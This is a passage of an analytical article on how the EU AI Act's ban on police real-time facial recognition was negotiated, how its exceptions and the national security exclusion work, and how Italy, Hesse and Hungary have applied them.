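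The text split Parliament's side. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List*, which relies on Euractiv's reporting, says Tudorache seems to have supported it for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of the Socialist group, whose party was in government in Madrid and wanted the Spanish presidency to end with a deal. Benifei, a member of her group, opposed it. Parliament's team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions.

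Talks resumed at 9 am on Friday, and the two sides reached a deal shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of negotiation. Agence Europe judged that Parliament had largely prevailed on foundation models and that the Council had the upper hand on security.

Parliament gave up its complete ban on real-time RBI and accepted post RBI as a high-risk use with conditions. It also gave up its ban on emotion recognition by police and border authorities, keeping it only for workplaces and schools. The governments accepted a closed list of offences, independent authorisation of each use, and a prior assessment of its effect on fundamental rights. They also accepted a ban on sorting people by race, politics or religion, but this concession was smaller than it first seemed because the adopted wording exempts the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

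### How the permitted uses changed

The table compares the purposes for which police could use real-time RBI. The Council's December 2022 version is its general approach, and the December 2023 version is the text Henning published.

| Version | Victims and missing people | Threats | Suspects and offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021, Commission | Specific potential victims of crime, including missing children | Specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack | 32 categories, maximum sentence of at least 3 years |
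| December 2022, Council | Specific potential victims of crime | Specific and substantial threat to critical infrastructure, life, health or physical safety; terrorist attacks | Same 32 categories, plus other specific offences carrying at least 5 years |
| June 2023, Parliament | None | None | None |
| October 2023, presidency | Victims of abduction, trafficking, or sexual exploitation of women and children | As in April 2021, plus serious disruption of infrastructure that harms many people | 16 offences |
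| December 2023, Council's trilogue text | As in October 2023 | Specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety; specific, genuine and foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack | 19 offences, at least 4 years |
| Final law | Specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; missing persons | Specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety; genuine and present, or genuine and foreseeable, threat of a terrorist attack | 16 offences, at least 4 years |

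The October list and the final list each contain 16 offences, but the final list drops racism and xenophobia, as well as arson, and adds environmental crime and the unlawful seizure of aircraft or ships. The December text also included computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods, which are not in the final list reproduced on the European Commission's *Annex II* page. The largest change from the Commission's 32 categories is the removal of common offences such as fraud, along with product piracy and helping people to enter a country without authorisation.

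The return of environmental crime weakens the claim that the list contains only the gravest offences. EDRi had ridiculed the Commission's draft for letting police use facial recognition to look for people smuggling exotic plants. The European Arrest Warrant's category of environmental crime includes trafficking in endangered plant species, and Annex II does not define the term more narrowly. Such a search would still require a national law permitting it, an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and a decision that the search was strictly necessary.

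The Council's December trilogue text allowed police to locate any "natural person" for a criminal investigation, which could have included a witness. The adopted text is narrower and requires the person to be suspected of an offence. It also keeps the governments' infrastructure exception only in the preamble, which recognises that a serious disruption of infrastructure can create an imminent threat to life or physical safety.

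But the final law gives police more room than the Commission's draft in two ways. The draft mentioned missing children as an example of potential crime victims, while the adopted text lets police search for any missing person, such as a hiker or a patient with dementia, even if no one suspects a crime. It also lets police act on a terrorist threat that is "foreseeable" but not imminent, which restores part of what France had sought in 2022.

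Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, described "narrow exceptions" for victims of three kinds of crime, a "specific and present terrorist threat", and suspects in listed offences. It did not mention foreseeable threats or searches for missing persons. The Council's trilogue text already included foreseeable threats, so the press release probably simplified what the negotiators had agreed. That text did not include searches for missing persons, which must have been added later, either during the negotiations or when officials drafted the final wording.

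The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the three purposes unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes against the original text.

### The national security exclusion

These limits do not cover systems that the Act excludes. The Commission had excluded only military systems, but France wanted to exclude national security too. On 18 November 2022, France told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence must stay "at all costs", according to minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting, and the general approach included the exclusion.

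In October 2023 the Spanish presidency suggested softer wording, closer to the EU treaties, under which the Act would not affect member states' powers over national security. The Council's December text also left those powers untouched, but it exempted outright only AI systems for exclusively military or defence purposes, regardless of who carried out the activity. The summary in eucrim's *Parliament and Council Reach Provisional Agreement on World's First AI Rules* gives the same two purposes. The adopted Article 2(3) also applies regardless of who carries out the activity, but it exempts systems used exclusively for "military, defence or national security purposes". The reference to national security therefore seems to have returned to the exemption at the very end of the talks or during the drafting that followed.

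A source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that Parliament had lost this battle, one of the toughest. The journalists conclude that police who cite national security can now freely use AI surveillance on a climate demonstration. A lawyer working for the EPP, which had wanted more room for police, told them that the article violated European law and every constitution.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, gives reasons to think the exclusion is narrower. The EU's Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that national security activities fall outside EU law only when the state carries them out itself, without imposing duties on private companies. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, and Vogiatzoglou argues that it therefore conflicts with case law that ranks above the AI Act. The Court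 also defined national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population. It distinguished these from ordinary public disorder and even from serious crime, so a government could hardly use the definition to cover a peaceful climate march.

The word "exclusively" is a further limit. If a security service uses a system to look for foreign agents and police use it to look for robbery suspects, the police must follow the Act for their searches. European human rights law still applies to both uses, and so does EU data protection law if the data came from a private company or the police.

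The hardest cases are likely to involve terrorism. The Court gave terrorist activities as an example of a national security threat, while Article 5 treats preventing a terrorist attack as police work that needs authorisation. A government that wanted to scan a railway station after a warning could plausibly describe the operation either way. If it chose national security, the AI Act would not require it to seek authorisation or notify a regulator, so a court might never learn of the operation or be able to reject that description.

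## How the final rule works, and what governments have done with it

The ban on real-time RBI has applied since 2 February 2025, eighteen months before most of the AI Act's other duties were originally due to start. Police can use an exception only if their country has passed a law permitting it and an authority outside the police approves the particular search. The procedure is in Article 5(2) to (7), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5*.

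### One search, step by step

Suppose a man abducts a seven-year-old girl outside a railway station. A witness saw them walking towards the platforms, her parents have supplied a recent photograph, and the police want to use live facial recognition on the station's cameras to find her. Searching for an abducted child is one of the purposes the Act permits.

However strong the police's case, the search is still illegal unless national law allows it for this purpose. Article 5(5) keeps this condition from the Commission's draft. The national law must also set out how police apply for permission, and the government must send the rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. A state may set stricter rules than the Act does.

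If a law permits live recognition, the police still need a fundamental rights impact assessment that sets out how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do and who will supervise it. They must also register the system in a section of an EU database that the public cannot see. In an emergency they may register late, but they may not delay the assessment. A force that expects to need live recognition therefore has to prepare for it in advance. Campaigners had feared that emergency powers would have this effect.

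The police then make a request that sets limits on time, place and persons. They might ask to scan the station's entrances and platforms for six hours. Article 5(2) allows them to use the system only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". That wording fits awkwardly with a search for someone whose whereabouts are unknown, but it does mean that the watchlist should contain the girl and not every missing child in the country. The police could add a photograph of the man if they have one and national law also covers suspects in kidnapping cases.

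A judicial authority or an independent administrative authority then applies the necessity and proportionality test from the Commission's draft, and its decision binds the police.

With a child possibly about to board a train, the police would probably use the emergency route and switch the system on before seeking authorisation. Under the final law, unlike the draft, they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data, results and outputs. The Act does not cover other evidence found by following up a match, such as a knife in the man's bag, so a court would have to decide what happens to it under national law.

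The Council's trilogue text of December 2023 would have required authorisation from a judge but given police 48 hours to request it. The final law also accepts authorisation from authorities other than judges, but police must request it within 24 hours. Article 5 does not limit how long the authority may take to answer.

The Act forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person if it is based solely on the system's output. If the system flags a girl on platform 4, an officer has to check the match, and police could not arrest the man beside her on the alert alone.

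Afterwards, the police must notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act. Those bodies send the Commission annual reports, and the Commission publishes a yearly summary for the whole EU. The reports must include the number of authorisation decisions and their outcomes. They need not include the number of faces scanned, the size of the watchlists or the error rate, although in October 2023 the Spanish presidency had suggested reporting the last two. A reader of the summary might therefore learn that judges approved 40 of 42 searches, but not whether those searches scanned ten thousand passers-by or ten million. The Act also sets no date for the first report.

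A company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether public authorities can be fined.

### A protest, a shoplifter and yesterday's footage

Suppose the police want to know who attended an unauthorised demonstration outside the same station. No listed purpose covers this, so neither a judge nor a national law can allow it. But if the police have good reason to think a murder suspect will be in the crowd, they can ask to search for him, and the cameras would then measure every demonstrator's face. The judge has to weigh the effect on those people, but the Act does not ban such searches at demonstrations.

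The police cannot use live facial recognition to look for a shoplifter, even if national law punishes theft with more than four years in prison, because ordinary theft is not on the list of offences (organised or armed robbery is). The shop can still try to use it within the limits of the GDPR, because Article 5's ban on it covers only law enforcement.

In the last variation, nobody reports the girl missing until the evening, and the police search the station's recordings the next morning. This is post RBI, so a different article applies. Article 26(10) of the AI Act (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) treats it as a high-risk use with conditions.

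| | Real-time RBI, Article 5 | Post RBI, Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act require a specific national law? | Yes | No |
| Which offences? | 16 listed, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Who authorises a search for a suspect? | A judicial or independent administrative authority | A judicial authority, or an administrative one whose decision a court can review |
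| Deadline for a late request | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Searches without authorisation | None, beyond the emergency period | The first identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence |
| Reporting | Regulators report to the Commission, which publishes a summary | Police report to regulators |

The exemption for a first identification is the most important difference, because it lets investigators run their most typical search of recorded footage without authorisation. They need authorisation when they already have a suspect or a convicted person and want to trace that person's movements through other recordings. The authorisation rule refers only to people suspected or convicted of an offence, so the search for the missing girl would not need authorisation either.

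Article 26(10) prohibits untargeted use with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of an offence or a specific missing person. But the requirement of a link to "a criminal offence" is easy to meet. If someone broke a window at a demonstration, police would have that link, and the argument would be about how many of the faces in the footage they strictly needed to identify.

### How long is a significant delay?

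Because the two sets of rules differ so much, it matters a great deal when live footage becomes recorded footage. The Act still gives no number of minutes. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the prohibition took effect, a delay is generally significant at least once the person is likely to have left the place where the camera captured her.

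The test fits the purpose of the rule, since police cannot stop someone who has already left, but it is hard to apply in advance. Identification after a ten-minute delay could count as post RBI in a station, where someone walking through is gone in two minutes, but as real-time RBI at a rally, where someone may stay for three hours. If a force ran each day's recordings through the software every evening, the guidelines' test would classify this as post RBI, which has looser rules, and the only obstacle would be the requirement of a link to an offence or a missing person.

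The guidelines are not binding, as Bundesnetzagentur points out, and the EU's Court of Justice could draw the line elsewhere.

The looser rule for police searches of recorded footage, Article 26(10), does not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027, along with the other main duties for high-risk uses such as policing. The amendment did not change the real-time exceptions. Until December 2027, searches of recorded footage depend on national law and the Law Enforcement Directive, as they did before the Act.

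### A ban or a guidebook

Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, presented the December 2023 deal as a "full ban" with three exceptions. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, replied that the exceptions amounted to a guidebook for using the technology.

Both descriptions are partly right. In a country that passes no law allowing live recognition, the ban Breton described is complete for police work. It is also stricter than the old rules, under which a force could argue that data protection law already allowed a strictly necessary scan. Access Now's description is more accurate for a government that wants live recognition. The Act gives it a list of purposes, a list of offences and a procedure, and a national law that copies them starts with a strong claim to be compatible with EU law. Ministers can also tell critics that they are only implementing a European regulation.

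### Italy's decree

Italy's government used that argument in 2026. Parliament had authorised it the previous September to adapt national law to the AI Act, and in June ministers approved a draft decree on police use of AI. The version sent to the lower house for its opinion is the Camera dei deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). In it, the government promised to respect fundamental rights, required trained staff to review automated results before police relied on them against anyone, and stated that the decree imposed no obligations beyond those already in the AI Act.

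The draft had three separate regimes for facial recognition (expert memorandum to the Camera dei deputati, 2026). Articles 8 and 9 covered real-time identification for prevention. Article 10 covered recorded images from places and events that raised public-order concerns. A third set of rules covered real-time identification in criminal proceedings. Much of the public debate did not distinguish between the three.

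Article 8 allowed live searches for two purposes: preventing a specific and serious threat, such as a terrorist attack or a danger to life, and finding missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. These closely follow the first two exceptions in the AI Act. In *AI Act all'italiana*, Franco Padella (2026) objected to weak controls, including renewable 15-day permits. The AI Act sets no maximum length for permits, but a search that runs for weeks looks less like an emergency measure than one that runs for an afternoon. Another memorandum to the Camera dei deputati (2026) called for Article 8 to be removed.

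The dispute reached Brussels in late July. Euronews' *Riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported that the Commission considered the practice prohibited in public spaces, and Magenta's *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026) described a warning that using AI to monitor citizens would break the rules. A flat prohibition would overstate the Act's effect on Article 8, since the Act permits live searches for the purposes that article listed. The warning applied more strongly to the plans for public events, which Padella saw as creating a database of the faces of everyone attending.

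*Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) also describes a week of friction within the government, between Fratelli d'Italia, the prime minister's party, and its partner Forza Italia. On 4 August ministers approved the decree with changes. According to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), police would have to build a separate watchlist for each operation from images they held lawfully and delete it when the permit expired. They could not use databases of faces collected in bulk from the internet.

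#### Who gives permission

The most serious objection, and the most technical, concerned how searches are approved. Under the procedure Il Post describes, a provincial police chief or another senior officer sends a reasoned request to the public prosecutor, who decides how, when and for how long police may use the system. In urgent cases police can start after telling the prosecutor orally and have 24 hours to make the request. The prosecutor then has another 24 hours to decide, so a search could run for two days before anyone outside the police had approved it. The prosecutor's deadline is still an improvement on the AI Act, which sets no time limit for that decision.

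For comparable steps in a criminal case, Italian law normally requires approval from the judge for preliminary investigations, who is neutral, unlike the prosecutor. A legal memorandum to the Camera dei deputati (2026) identified this difference as the critical point of Article 8. The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Prokuratuur* (2021) supports the objection. It held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation and may later bring the case is not independent enough to approve police access to phone records. Italy transferred the power to approve such access to judges later that year.

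The government can reasonably answer that the AI Act requires a "judicial authority", and that Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and do not take orders from ministers. According to the same memorandum, the drafters modelled the procedure on preventive phone tapping, which prosecutors already authorise. When police are looking for a hiker with dementia, there is also no prosecution, so the prosecutor has no conflict of interest. This last argument is much weaker when the search is for an abducted child, because the prosecutor who authorises it will very likely want to prosecute the abductor.

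Accounts of how the August compromise settled this do not quite agree. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported a double check by prosecutor and judge. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said that control would be divided between the two but did not explain how. Il Post, citing Il Sole 24 Ore, wrote that the request would still go to the prosecutor. These accounts are compatible if prosecutors approve preventive searches and judges approve searches for suspects, but that division would not resolve the objection to Article 8.

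#### What began on 30 September

The decree became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 and entered into force on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a legal news summary, reports that besides the two purposes in Article 8, police can use real-time identification to locate or verify the identity of people against whom there is sufficient evidence of certain offences, and to search for fugitives. Italy has therefore used all three of the AI Act's exceptions.

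The rules for events also survived in a limited form. At some venues and events, police may link images of people's faces to the identity details on their tickets. They may run facial recognition only after an offence, and the system deletes the data automatically after seven days. Ministers could truthfully say that there would be no permanent biometric archive, but the system may still hold a football supporter's data for a week even if they have done nothing wrong.

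Italian police gained a legal power to use real-time facial recognition that day, but this does not show that any Italian camera was searching a crowd. Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026) stressed that the law does not provide for automatic or continuous use, and a police force still needs a system, an impact assessment and an authorisation before it can scan anyone. McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026) described Italy's "deployment", and other headlines gave a similar impression.

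### Frankfurt and Budapest

German states largely set their own police law, and Hesse acted before Italy, changing its law in December 2024. In July 2025, its police began using live facial recognition on cameras in the district around Frankfurt's main station. With a court order, they may search for missing people, victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and people who pose a terrorist threat. These uses are very close to the invented case of the girl, and close to what supporters of the exceptions asked for in 2023. The system also puts permanent cameras with recognition software in a busy part of a large city, and a change in the law would be enough to widen their use.

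In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that break the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. The measure was aimed at Budapest Pride, and participants faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The march went ahead on 28 June 2025 with the city's support and drew a very large crowd. In July, police announced that they would not take action against the participants.

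If police had identified the marchers live, they would have broken the AI Act. Attending a banned march is a minor offence that is not on the list, and national law cannot add to it. But the Hungarian system sends still images to a forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs, so the government could call this post RBI. Civil liberties groups replied that a comparison fast enough to give police a name during the march counts as real time. They have a good argument under the Commission's test, because someone marching for several hours has not left.

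If the comparison took place days later, the prohibition would not apply, and the rule on retrospective ("post") remote biometric identification was not yet in force. The marchers would have had to rely on data protection and human rights law, including the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Glukhin*.
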